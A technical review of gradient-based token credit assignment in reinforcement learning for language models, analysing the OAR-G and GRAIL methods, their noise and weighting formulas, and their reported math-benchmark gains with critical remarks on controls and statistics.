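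Pala and colleagues multiply the gradient and the embedding entry by entry, as in a dot product, but take the length of the resulting vector instead of adding up its entries. Positive and negative entries then can't cancel. For token 1 the products are 2 and −2, so the score is 2.83, even though the straight-line estimate of the effect of removing the token is zero. This score is better understood as a measure of how strongly a token's embedding is involved in the output than as an estimate of the masking test's result.

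Zhang and colleagues compared the gradient norm with the signed dot product by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the dot product scored 44.5 and the two versions of the norm scored 38.7 and 38.0. The dot product also scored highest on two of the other three benchmarks and was within a point of the best on the last. The paper concludes that even the norms clearly beat ordinary GRPO, but the GRPO scores in this comparison are identical to the untrained model's scores in the main results. Compared with the GRPO scores in the main results, both norms did better on two benchmarks and worse on two, while the dot product did better on all four. The benefit in this experiment therefore seems to depend on keeping the gradient's direction.

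### Choosing the output to differentiate

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes that the established gradient methods for explaining language models all reduce the output to a single number, usually the score or log-probability of one token. In reinforcement learning, the choice of this number determines what a high influence score means.

Pala and colleagues take the gradient of the log-probability of the rollout's own answer, so a high score marks a token that this answer depended on, whether or not the answer was correct. Li and colleagues use the KL divergence between two answer distributions, which also reflects changes in the probabilities of answers the rollout didn't give. They first have to add noise to the embeddings, because otherwise the two distributions would be identical and the divergence would be at its minimum, where the gradient is zero.

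The other options, the log-probability of a judge's verdict and a reward model's output, are based on a judgement of the answer's quality. A high token score then means that the token affected this judgement. This is closer to what training is supposed to improve, but it depends on how reliable the judge or reward model is.

The scores also depend on which quantity is differentiated. In the toy model, differentiating $2a + 0.5b - 1$, the number that goes into the sigmoid, gives scores of 2 and 0.5. These equal the amounts by which that number falls when the corresponding input is set to zero, because the expression is linear. Differentiating the probability instead of its logarithm multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. This also holds for an answer with several tokens, because the sum of their log-probabilities is the logarithm of the whole answer's probability.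 Differentiating the sum of the tokens' separate probabilities could change the ranking, because it gives less weight to the less probable tokens.

Scores based on a plain log-probability are also high for tokens that only make the answer's form more predictable. In the cookie problem, the words "the number of cookies is" raise the probability of both 64 and 56. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) deals with this by differentiating the output for one token minus the output for an alternative. With 64 and 56, this would largely cancel the contribution of words that support both and leave the tokens that favoured 64 over 56. The method needs a sensible alternative for every answer, which a group of rollouts with different answers could supply.

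### What the backward pass can reach

Methods that differentiate the policy's answer must first locate it in the generated text. Pala and colleagues read the answer from the box in which the model is told to write its final result. Li and colleagues look for a pair of tags around the answer. Because the model doesn't reliably write these tags early in training, Li and colleagues first differentiate the next-token scores at the end of the text and switch to the answer later. A rollout that reaches the length limit before giving an answer has nothing to differentiate, and Pala and colleagues exclude it from training.

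Tokens after the answer get a score of zero, because a language model reads from left to right and nothing it writes after the answer can affect the probability it gave to the answer. The last token of the answer also gets zero. If the model writes 64 as two tokens, the 6 affects the probability of the 4, but the 4 comes too late to affect the probability of either token. A zero score in these positions doesn't mean a token is unimportant. For example, the token that ends the response matters because the model still has to learn when to stop. Pala and colleagues therefore set the weights of the answer and of everything after it by hand.

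A judge or reward model avoids both problems, since it reads the whole response before it gives a verdict. But it has to split the text into tokens as the policy does, or its scores won't line up with the policy's tokens. For this reason, Hu and colleagues chose pairs of models that share a vocabulary. The judge's or reward model's weights also have to be available, because a backward pass can't run through a service that returns only text.

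### Gradients with respect to the weights

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use gradients to choose what to train on, but most use parameter gradients, which describe how the output would change if the model's weights changed, and therefore how training on a token would change the model. An input gradient instead describes how the output would change with different text.

*GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses parameter gradients to select tokens, training only on the 20% that would change the weights most. An ordinary backward pass adds up the parameter gradients of all the tokens, and separating them would take too much computation. The paper therefore approximates the size of each token's gradient by multiplying the token's entropy by its advantage, with adjustments for clipping and the KL penalty. It proves that as the policy becomes almost certain of a token, the ratio between the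 logarithm of the entropy and the logarithm of the size of the gradient with respect to the next-token scores (logits) approaches 1. On math problems, the method improved accuracy by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

The two kinds of gradient can lead to opposite choices. Suppose that in the cookie solution the policy was evenly split between "Now" and "So", but 99% sure of the second 8 in 8 × 8, with the remaining 1% on a single other digit. The entropy is 0.69 for "Now" and 0.056 for the 8. Both tokens have the same advantage, so the measure of Lv and colleagues scores "Now" about 12 times as high as the 8. An input gradient doesn't depend on how sure the policy was. It should give "Now" a score near zero, and it can give the 8 a high score if the later text doesn't repeat the result.

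Other methods compare whole rollouts. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses values from the forward pass to estimate the direction in which each rollout would push the weights. A correct rollout gets a larger reward if its direction differs from those of the other correct rollouts, and a wrong one gets a larger penalty if its direction differs from theirs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 20.1% of problems per attempt on the 2025 AIME, a difficult math competition, compared with 17.5% for the best alternative tested. Instead of using a verifier, *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) ranks the rollouts in a group by gradient size and uses the ranks as rewards.

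Parameter gradients can also help select training problems. *GradAlign* (2026) picks problems whose gradients point in the same direction as the gradient on a small validation set. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) calls a similar quantity a problem's influence, meaning the problem's effect on what the model learns. In this report, influence means a token's effect on an answer, measured on existing text with the model's weights fixed.

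Hu and colleagues connect the two questions by using the input gradient to find which changes in the policy's next-token scores would raise the reward, then checking how well the planned training update agrees with those changes. When they removed the angle between the update and those changes and kept only their lengths, training collapsed. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, was 1.5%, compared with 49.6% for the full method and 37.4% for uniform credit. Lengths alone indicate where the reward is sensitive but not whether an update would raise or lower it, so training could strongly reinforce a token that lowered the reward.

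## OAR-G: measuring sensitivity with noise in the embeddings

OAR-G is the gradient counterpart of OAR-P, the masking test that Li and colleagues use to score tokens. They published both in January 2026 and presented the work in July at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. OAR-P has to test a rollout's tokens one at a time, whereas OAR-G adds random noise to all their embeddings at once, measures how far the answer distribution moves, and scores every token with one backward pass.

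### From a clean answer to a noisy one

The method starts from a finished rollout whose reasoning tokens have the embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_T$. A first forward pass gives the clean answer distribution, $P_0$. For the second forward pass, Li and colleagues add noise to each embedding:

$$\tilde e_t = e_t + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

This adds a separate random number, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, to every entry of every reasoning embedding. The model then produces a noisy answer distribution, $P_\epsilon$. The KL divergence between the two distributions is the single number from which the backward pass starts:

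$$J = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0 \,\|\, P_\epsilon), \qquad g_t = \nabla_{e_t} J, \qquad I_t = |g_t \cdot e_t|$$

The score $I_t$ is the absolute dot product of the gradient and the embedding.

Li and colleagues call $P_0$ the teacher and $P_\epsilon$ the student, terms from distillation, in which one model learns to match another's outputs. A teacher normally stays fixed, so they presumably treat $P_0$ as a constant in the backward pass, but the paper doesn't specify this. It also doesn't give the value of $\sigma$ or the number of noise draws per rollout. All three settings affect what the score means, so anyone who wants to reproduce the scores would need to get them from the code. XINGYUN Lab, a research group that took part in the work, lists a public repository for the code.

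### Why the gradient is zero without noise

Li and colleagues don't derive what the score measures, but the derivation is short. Let $z_v$ be the number that the softmax function turns into the probability of answer $v$. If $P_0$ stays fixed, the chain rule gives

$$g_t = \sum_v \left(P_\epsilon(v) - P_0(v)\right) \nabla_{e_t} z_v$$

with the derivatives on the right taken at the noisy embeddings. Each answer counts in proportion to how much the noise happened to change its probability. Without noise the two distributions are equal, every difference is zero, and so is the gradient of every token.

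The KL divergence is at its minimum without noise, so its gradient there is zero. *Jacobian Scopes* points out that in language models, any first-order score for a change in the whole distribution is zero at the original input. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) solved the same problem in classifiers, also by computing the gradient a small random distance from the original input.

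For small noise, the expansion has to go to second order. Stack all the embeddings into one long vector and all the noise into another, $\epsilon$. Then

$$J \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \epsilon^\top F \epsilon, \qquad F = \sum_v P_0(v)\, \nabla \log P_0(v)\, \nabla \log P_0(v)^\top$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. It describes how strongly the answer distribution responds when the embeddings move in any given direction. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) works through this expansion for an ordinary classifier. Differentiating it with respect to the noisy embeddings gives

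$$g \approx F\epsilon, \qquad g_t \approx \sum_s F_{ts}\, \epsilon_s$$

where $F_{ts}$ is the block of the matrix that links positions $t$ and $s$. The gradient for one token therefore depends on the noise at every position. A token's score can change because a different token received different noise.

If $P_0$ isn't fixed, moving an embedding shifts the clean and noisy distributions together, and the terms proportional to the noise cancel. The remaining terms are proportional to the square of the noise and depend on how $F$ changes with the embeddings. The result would measure how a token affects the model's sensitivity, which is not what Li and colleagues set out to estimate.

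### What one draw of noise measures

The earlier toy model, in which the answer's probability is $\sigma(2a + 0.5b - 1)$, shows how much the randomness affects the scores when there are only two possible answers. With $a = b = 1$, the probability is 0.818. Suppose the noise adds 0.1 to $a$ and −0.2 to $b$. The probability rises to 0.832, and the scores are 0.029 for $a$ and 0.007 for $b$. If the noise instead adds −0.3 to $a$ and 0.1 to $b$, the scores are 0.193 and 0.048. Both are almost seven times as large as before, but $a$ still scores four times as high as $b$.

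With two answers, the noise can change only the balance between them, so it multiplies all the scores by the same factor, and plain gradient × input would give the same four-to-one ratio. Masking gives a ratio of about 20 to 1, since setting $a$ to zero produces a KL divergence of 0.41 and setting $b$ to zero produces one of 0.021. For small changes, the masking influence grows with the square of a token's contribution, while the OAR-G score grows in proportion to the contribution. OAR-G gets the order right here but makes the tokens look more alike than masking does.

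With three answers, the noise can also change how the tokens rank. Suppose the model gives 0.8 to the answer 64 and 0.1 each to 56 and 48. One token supports only 56 and another supports only 48, each with a gradient × input of 1 on $z_v$ for its answer. If the noise shifts the probabilities to 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, the first token scores 0.05 and the second scores zero. If it shifts them to 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the scores are reversed. A third token that supports 64 just as strongly scores 0.05 both times. A single draw can therefore give reliable scores to tokens that support the main answer, but arbitrary scores to tokens that only favour one unlikely answer over another.

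The dot product is a first-order estimate of how much the existing gap between the clean and noisy distributions would change if the token's embedding moved to zero. The gap exists only because of the noise, and its gradient comes from the second-order term. The score is therefore better described as a random sample of the distribution's curvature than as a first-order approximation of how strongly perturbing a token would affect the answer distribution, which is how Li and colleagues describe it.

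Averaging over several noise draws would make the sensitivity estimate less random, provided the absolute value is taken before averaging. For small noise, $g_t \cdot e_t$ is positive as often as negative and averages to zero. Its absolute value has a positive average, with a standard deviation across draws of about 76% of that average. Using 16 draws would reduce this to 19%, but would require 16 noisy forward passes and 16 backward passes. Some of the variation is harmless because it affects all tokens equally, as in the toy model. How much is harmless depends on how many answers have substantial probability under the model.

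### Ways to make the score less random

The work on classifiers suggests one remedy, which is to repeat the gradient computation. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) looked for the small change to an input that would most alter a classifier's output, so that they could train the classifier to resist it. For a small change, this is the direction in which the Fisher matrix is largest. The 2015 version of the procedure starts in a random direction, computes the gradient there, uses the gradient as the next direction and repeats. Each round multiplies the direction by the matrix, which strengthens the dominant component relative to the rest. OAR-G in effect stops after the first round. Another round or two would leave less of the original noise in the scores, but each would need another forward and backward pass.

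*Jacobian Scopes* measures sensitivity without adding noise. Its Fisher Scope method calculates the Fisher matrix for the last hidden layer directly from the next-token probabilities and the model's output weights. It uses this matrix to find the direction in that layer to which the next-token distribution is most sensitive, then runs one backward pass to measure how strongly each input token can push the layer in that direction. The result is the same every time, and a token's score can't be affected by noise at other positions.

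The paper tested Fisher Scope by replacing the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recording how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. On LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on distant clues, the combined measure for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was −1.32 for Fisher Scope, −1.28 for gradient × input and −0.26 for tokens chosen at random, where lower is better. Fisher Scope's advantage over gradient × input was much smaller than either method's advantage over chance. Using up to 256 directions instead of one improved the result only slightly.

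That last finding slightly supports OAR-G. If one direction accounts for most of the useful sensitivity, the noise mainly scales all the scores together, as in the two-answer case. But that comparison covered only single next-token predictions by the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on LAMBADA passages. The answer to a math problem can have several tokens, and nobody has shown that one direction is enough for such answers.

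### From scores to weights

Li and colleagues convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 within each rollout. They take $\bar I_t = \log(1 + I_t)$, subtract the rollout's smallest value, $m$, and divide by the gap between $m$ and the largest value, $M$:

$$\hat I_t = \frac{\bar I_t - m}{M - m}$$

The logarithm is meant to keep a few very large scores from dwarfing the rest, but its effect depends on the size of the noise. For small scores, $\log(1 + I)$ is close to $I$. Raw scores of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 become 0, 0.09 and 1. If all three were 100 times as large, they would become 0, 0.26 and 1. A change in $\sigma$ can therefore change the final weights even if it multiplies all scores by the same factor.

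The next step, which the paper calls bi-level reshaping, uses a threshold $\tau$ and a boost $\beta$. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

$$\omega_t = \begin{cases} \hat I_t / \tau & \text{if } \hat I_t < \tau \\[4pt] 1 + \beta\, \dfrac{\hat I_t - \tau}{1 - \tau} & \text{if } \hat I_t \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

A token below the threshold gets a value below 1, and a token above it gets up to $1 + \beta$. The method then rescales the values to average 1 across the rollout. The main experiments used a threshold of 0.4 and a boost of 2. The table shows the calculation for five tokens and applies the result to a correct rollout with an advantage of +1.73.

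| Scaled score | Value before rescaling | Final weight | Token's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.77 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1.54 | 2.66 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.31 | 4.00 |

The values before rescaling add up to 6.5, so the common factor is 5/6.5, or about 0.77, and a token exactly at the threshold gets less credit than under GRPO. Scaling the scores to a range of 0 to 1 means that the lowest-scoring token in every rollout gets no credit, however important it is in absolute terms. No weight is negative, so a token's update always keeps the direction set by the rollout's reward.

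Li and colleagues say that the rescaling keeps the overall size of the update the same. It does keep the sum of the weights the same, but the update can still grow. If the updates for different tokens point in unrelated directions and are equally long, the weights in the table make the combined update about 30% longer than equal weights would. The paper also measures how concentrated the credit is, with a ratio that equals 1 when all weights are equal:

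$$\frac{\left(\sum_t w_t\right)^2}{T \sum_t w_t^2}$$

For the five tokens it is 0.59, the same as if three tokens shared the credit equally and the other two got almost none.

The paper describes the threshold in two ways. In the formula, it is a scaled score. But the paper also gives the 70th percentile of a rollout's scores as an example and says that a threshold of 0.4 boosts the top 60% of tokens, which treats it as a percentile. Both readings give the same result in the table, where three of the five tokens score 0.4 or more, but they could give very different results in a real rollout. Pala and colleagues found that a related gradient score is several orders of magnitude higher for a few tokens than for most. Suppose that ten tokens in a rollout of 1,000 have a scaled score of 1 and the rest have 0.02. If the threshold is a score of 0.4, the ten get a weight of about 38 and the rest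 get 0.63. If it is the 40th percentile, which here is a score of 0.02, the ten get 2.9 and the rest get 0.98.

### Results of training

Li and colleagues trained three models from the Qwen2.5 family on DAPO-Math, a set of math problems. They generated eight rollouts per problem and limited each response to 1,024 tokens. Their GRPO baseline included a looser upper limit on how far an update may raise a token's probability, a change introduced with DAPO.

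One control gave every token a random weight between 0 and 1. Another added a bonus to the advantage of high-entropy tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter math-trained model, the comparison also included KTAE, which needs no extra model and adjusts a token's advantage according to how strongly that token is associated with correct answers.

The reported averages for the two 7-billion-parameter models combine pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, with pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. They include pass@1 on five benchmarks and pass@32 on three of those five (the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2023 AMC, another math competition), so those three count twice. The table also gives the plain mean of the five pass@1 scores, which is closer to what a user would experience. The results for the smallest model are pass@1 averages over three benchmarks.

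| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, reported average | Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 | Math-7B, reported average | Math-7B, pass@1 | Math-1.5B, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.3 | 49.8 | 57.3 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Random weights | 51.1 | 49.6 | 56.8 | 55.5 | 47.8 |
| Entropy bonus | 52.5 | 51.1 | 57.9 | 56.8 | 48.9 |
| KTAE | – | – | 59.0 | 57.7 | – |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 51.6 | 59.2 | 57.8 | 49.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 51.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 49.7 |

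OAR-G beat GRPO on pass@1 by 1.8 points on both larger models and by 1.4 on the smallest. For comparison, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's mean pass@1 from 34.2 to 49.8. OAR-P scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than OAR-G, so replacing the masking test with a noisy gradient reduced accuracy only slightly.

The entropy bonus is a tougher comparison than GRPO because it uses probabilities the model has already computed. On Qwen2.5-7B, it gained 1.3 points, compared with 1.8 for OAR-G. On the AMC, it scored slightly higher than OAR-G in pass@1 on all three models. KTAE, which also doesn't use input gradients, was within 0.1 points of OAR-G on pass@1 and ahead of both OAR methods on the 2025 AIME, although some of its other scores come from its original paper rather than a new run.

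The comparison also changes both the signal and how it modifies the advantage. The entropy bonus is added to the advantage, up to a fixed fraction of the advantage's size. In a failed rollout, where the advantage is negative, the bonus reduces the penalty on tokens the policy was unsure about. OAR multiplies the advantage by a weight, which increases the penalty on influential tokens. To find out whether influence is a better signal than entropy, Li and colleagues would have needed to apply the same threshold and boost to entropy.

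Random weights aren't a perfect control either. They average 0.5, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling them to average 1 or matching the uneven distribution of OAR's weights. A better control would shuffle each rollout's OAR weights among its tokens. That would keep the distribution of weights and remove only the information about which token should get which weight.

For every model, GRPO had the lowest average score, followed by the entropy bonus, OAR-G and then OAR-P. But the differences between neighbours in this ranking are often under a point, and the paper gives no error bars or repeat runs. Each AIME has 30 problems, so solving one more of them within 32 attempts adds 3.3 points to pass@32. On Qwen2.5-7B, OAR-G's pass@32 was higher than GRPO's by 2.2 points on the 2025 AIME and 2.8 on the 2024 one, both equivalent to less than one problem. In later tests by Pala and colleagues,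 OAR-G beat GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model but did worse than GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter one.

Li and colleagues also report that the OAR runs reached higher rewards in fewer steps and that their entropy did not collapse early. Entropy collapses when a policy becomes nearly certain of every token. Its rollouts then look alike, so GRPO has few differences in reward to learn from. The higher pass@32 scores are consistent with this, because a policy benefits from 32 attempts only if they vary. On the 2024 AIME, GRPO lowered the pass@32 of the math-trained 7-billion-parameter model from 49.4% to 48.9%, while OAR-G raised it to 51.7%.

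### When the threshold is wrong

The gain depends heavily on the threshold. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with OAR-G at four other settings. The weights in the table below are for the same five tokens as before, calculated by taking the threshold as a scaled score and using a boost of 2 throughout.

| Threshold | Weights for scaled scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
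| None (GRPO) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 90.5% | 75.8% |
| 0 (boost only) | 0.52, 0.73, 0.94, 1.25, 1.56 | 81.5% | 61.3% |
| 0.3 | 0, 0.47, 0.91, 1.51, 2.11 | 91.2% | 78.1% |
| 0.4 (main runs) | 0, 0.38, 0.77, 1.54, 2.31 | 91.4% | 78.7% |
| 0.7 | 0, 0.29, 0.59, 1.03, 3.09 | 89.8% | 74.2% |
| 1 (suppress only) | 0, 0.43, 0.87, 1.52, 2.17 | 85.2% | 70.1% |

Three of the five thresholds did worse than ordinary GRPO. The boost-only run learned quickly, then became unstable and ended below the untrained model's 82.0% on GSM8K. The suppress-only run was stable but learned inefficiently. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best and worst thresholds differ by 17 points, while OAR-G and OAR-P differ by 0.3. How a method turns influence into weights evidently matters more than how precisely it measures influence.

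The weights in the table don't explain these results well. Thresholds of 0.3 and 1 give almost the same weights, but their results on MATH500 differ by 8 points. The weights would be close for any scores, not just those of the five tokens. With a boost of 2 and a threshold of one third, both halves of the formula reduce to $3\hat I_t$, and rescaling removes the 3. A threshold of 1 gives $\hat I_t$, so the final weights at one third and 1 are identical. The weights at 0.3 differ from these by at most about 11%.

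The results make more sense if the threshold was a percentile. A threshold of 0.3 would then suppress only the lowest 30% of tokens and leave most others with fairly similar weights, while a threshold of 1 would still make every weight proportional to its score. With a threshold of 1, nearly all tokens in a rollout with a few very high scores would lose most of their credit, which could explain the slow learning.

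Neither reading explains why the boost-only run collapsed. At a threshold of 0, every value before rescaling lies between 1 and 3, so each token gets between a third and three times its usual credit. This is the mildest reweighting of the five, and GRPO, which weights tokens equally, didn't collapse. Perhaps suppressing the least influential tokens stabilises training when others are boosted, or perhaps the run was unlucky. It is impossible to tell without repeat runs, and the same uncertainty applies to the much smaller gains in the main results.

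Li and colleagues don't explain how they chose the threshold of 0.4. Their threshold experiments used GSM8K and MATH500, which are also two of the five benchmarks in the main comparison. If they chose 0.4 by its scores on these two benchmarks, some of OAR-G's lead on them comes from tuning.

### How much time the noise method takes

Li and colleagues call the overhead of OAR-G negligible in the abstract and modest elsewhere in the paper. Modest is the fairer description, because the update phase took 1.4 times as long as with GRPO. It took 4.2 times as long as GRPO with parallel OAR-P and 18.7 times as long with serial OAR-P.

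They could defend the stronger claim by pointing out that the timings leave out rollout generation, which often takes up most of a training step. If generation takes 70% of the step under GRPO, OAR-G makes the whole step 12% longer, parallel OAR-P almost doubles it, and serial OAR-P makes it more than six times as long. If generation takes only half the step, OAR-G makes it 20% longer. OAR-P's pass@1 was at most half a point higher than OAR-G's.

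The gap should widen with longer responses. OAR-P needs one masked copy for each token, so a rollout of 10,000 tokens needs about ten times as many copies as one of 1,000, and each copy is ten times as long. OAR-G still needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Pala and colleagues object even to the second forward pass, which is needed only to create the noisy distribution. Their method avoids it by differentiating the likelihood of the answer instead.

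## GRAIL: differentiating the likelihood of the answer

GRAIL, which Pala and colleagues published in June 2026, scores each token before the final answer by its estimated influence on the probability that the policy assigns to its own answer. Across five models, GRAIL beat GRPO by an average of 3.60 percentage points, about twice the gain that Li and colleagues reported for OAR-G. It is hard to tell how much of GRAIL's gain comes from the gradient scores.

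### From the boxed answer to a weight

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the positions of the tokens inside the box where the model writes its final answer, right or wrong. The answer loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} = -\sum_{t \in \mathcal{F}} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

and a backward pass from it gives a gradient for every token embedding. The raw score of token $t$ is

$$s_t = \left\| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}}{\partial e_t} \odot e_t \right\|_2$$

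where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This is the norm of the elementwise product, which ignores whether a token made the answer more or less likely.

A few tokens score several orders of magnitude higher than the rest. GRAIL therefore takes the logarithm of each score and standardises the results within the rollout:

$$w_t = 1 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{\log(s_t + \epsilon) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

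Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rollout's log-scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. GRAIL then clips each token's weight to between 0.5 and 5 and multiplies the advantage by it. The table shows the calculation for five invented tokens, with and without the logarithm.

| Raw score | Weight without the logarithm | Weight with the logarithm |
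|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.50 (0.29 before clipping) |
| 0.0001 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 0.001 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.71 |

The logarithm makes the weights rise in even steps, whereas without it one token stands out and the three lowest are almost indistinguishable. But with the logarithm, a token with 10,000 times the score of another gets only about three times the weight.

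The lower limit matters much more than the upper one. If the log-scores are roughly normally distributed, about 16% of tokens have weights below 0.5, which are raised to 0.5. Reaching the upper limit of 5 would require a log-score eight standard deviations above the mean. The highest log-score among 1,000 tokens would typically be a little over three standard deviations above the mean, which gives a weight of about 2.6.

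Multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change the weights, so GRAIL avoids the dependence on scale that complicates OAR-G. But it also gives every rollout about the same spread of weights, whether a few tokens decided the answer or none did. GRAIL treats the weights as constants when updating the policy. Pala and colleagues conclude that the update remains a valid policy gradient, although weights that depend on how a rollout turned out can bias it.

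### Three corrections by hand

GRAIL overrides the formula for three kinds of token. The first is the tokens of the answer, which all get the maximum weight of 5. Pala and colleagues explain that these tokens often score low because their gradient is mostly self-referential. The last answer token always scores zero.

The second correction gives a neutral weight of 1 to the tokens that open and close the box. The opening often scores high because it comes just before the answer, although it would make any answer more predictable. Phrases such as "the number of cookies is" can have the same effect, but GRAIL doesn't correct for them.

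Tokens after the answer also get a weight of 1. They score zero, so the formula would usually halve their updates, and Pala and colleagues worried that this would make the model less certain about when to stop.

As the paper describes the method, the zeros still count towards $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which can distort the other weights. Suppose ten of a rollout's 200 tokens score zero, and the other log-scores have a mean of −7 and a standard deviation of 2. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, each zero has a log-score of −18.4. Before clipping, including the zeros raises the average weight of the other 190 tokens from 1 to 1.09 and reduces the standard deviation of their weights from 0.5 to 0.32. The effect would be smaller in a longer rollout with ten zeros.

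### Results on five models

Pala and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, two OctoThinker models, and a Llama model that had already been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They trained each model for 200 steps on DeepMath-103K, a set of math problems, with eight rollouts per problem and up to 4,096 tokens per response. They then tested the models on MATH500, the 2023 AMC, the 2024 AIME, and three sets of university and olympiad problems called College Math, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. Each model attempted every benchmark problem three times.

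The last column of the table converts the AIME percentages into the number of correct attempts.

| Model | GRPO | GRAIL | Gain | Correct AIME attempts out of 90, GRPO and GRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.20 | 58.86 | 3.66 | 25 and 33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.72 | 62.04 | 4.32 | 33 and 43 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 19.27 | 22.88 | 3.61 | 1 and 3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 23.00 | 26.82 | 3.82 | 2 and 4 |
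| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.18 | 50.73 | 2.55 | 19 and 23 |

The paper highlights the AIME, where OctoThinker-8B "doubles its accuracy" from two correct attempts to four, out of 90 (three at each of 30 problems). Each additional correct attempt adds 1.1 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores varied by up to 15 points on the 2024 AIME and 13 on the 2023 AMC when only the random seed of the evaluation changed. Averaging three attempts reduces this variation by a factor of about 1.7, but it is still large compared with most of the gains.

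These two small benchmarks have a strong effect on the average. GRAIL's mean gain was 6.5 points on the AMC, which has 40 problems, and 5.8 on the AIME, but 2.3 across the other four benchmarks. Counting every problem equally, instead of every benchmark, would reduce the overall gain from 3.6 points to about 2.7. (This assumes 200 problems each for College Math and OlympiadBench, which fits their reported scores.)

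Pala and colleagues report a Wilcoxon signed-rank test with a p-value of $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$. The test compares GRAIL with GRPO on 30 pairs of scores, one for each combination of model and benchmark, and assumes the pairs are independent. But all six pairs for a model come from the same two training runs, so a lucky run would raise several scores at once, and only five comparisons are independent. GRAIL won all five, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if the two methods were equally good.

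The paper lists a single random seed, 42, for training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calls a gain of 2 points from one seed indefensible because results vary too much between seeds. The agreement between five models partly makes up for the single seed and is better evidence than any one gain.

The extra backward pass also slows training, which took 49% to 60% longer than with GRPO in the four cases Pala and colleagues timed. For Qwen3-8B, training took 4 hours instead of 2.5, and GRPO could have run about 320 steps in that time instead of 200. They compared the methods after equal numbers of steps, so the results don't show which is better given equal computing time.

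### Applying the weights only to wrong rollouts

The paper's formulas apply the weights to every rollout, but in another experiment Pala and colleagues applied them only to correct rollouts or only to wrong ones. The remaining rollouts presumably kept uniform credit.

| Model | GRPO | Correct rollouts only | All rollouts | Wrong rollouts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.20 | 53.33 | 58.15 | 58.86 |
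| Qwen3-8B | 57.72 | 58.20 | 58.79 | 62.04 |

The scores in the last column match GRAIL's main results for the Qwen3 models on every benchmark, so those results come from the variant that weights only wrong rollouts. It is unclear from the paper which variant produced the results for the other three models. Weighting all rollouts reduces GRAIL's gain from 3.66 to 2.95 points on Qwen3-4B, and from 4.32 to 1.07 on Qwen3-8B. Choosing the best of three variants by their benchmark scores also tends to overstate the gain on those benchmarks.

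Pala and colleagues suggest that GRAIL is better at finding errors than at finding the decisive steps of a correct solution. But the effect of weighting correct rollouts is erratic. On Qwen3-8B, it raises the score by 0.5 points when wrong rollouts have uniform credit, but lowers the score by 3.3 points when they are also weighted. On Qwen3-4B, it lowers the score by 1.9 points in the first case and 0.7 in the second. The two kinds of weighting might interact in a complicated way, but differences of this size could also come from random variation between runs.

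There is also reason to expect changes to wrong rollouts to matter more than changes to correct ones, whatever the weights measure. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B on its wrong rollouts alone. It solved 94.0% of MATH test problems per attempt, against 93.9% with GRPO. Training on correct rollouts alone didn't improve the model.

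### Saliency or a heavier penalty on wrong answers

The variant that weights only wrong rollouts redistributes the penalty among the reasoning tokens according to their scores. It also makes the penalty on the tokens of the wrong answer five times as large, using a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the gradient. In a group with two correct rollouts out of eight, GRAIL's version of the advantage is −0.25 for a wrong rollout. Most reasoning tokens would get between −0.125 and −0.65, while each token of the wrong answer would get −1.25.

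The fixed rule might explain the pattern in the table. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) multiplied the advantage by five for the most probable 20% of tokens. Doing this in wrong rollouts raised the policy's entropy, which helps the policy keep exploring, while doing it in correct rollouts made entropy fall faster. The tokens of a final answer are usually among the most probable in a rollout because the model has already worked out the answer. A weight of 5 on them could therefore help in wrong rollouts and hurt in correct ones, even if the gradient scores contained no information.

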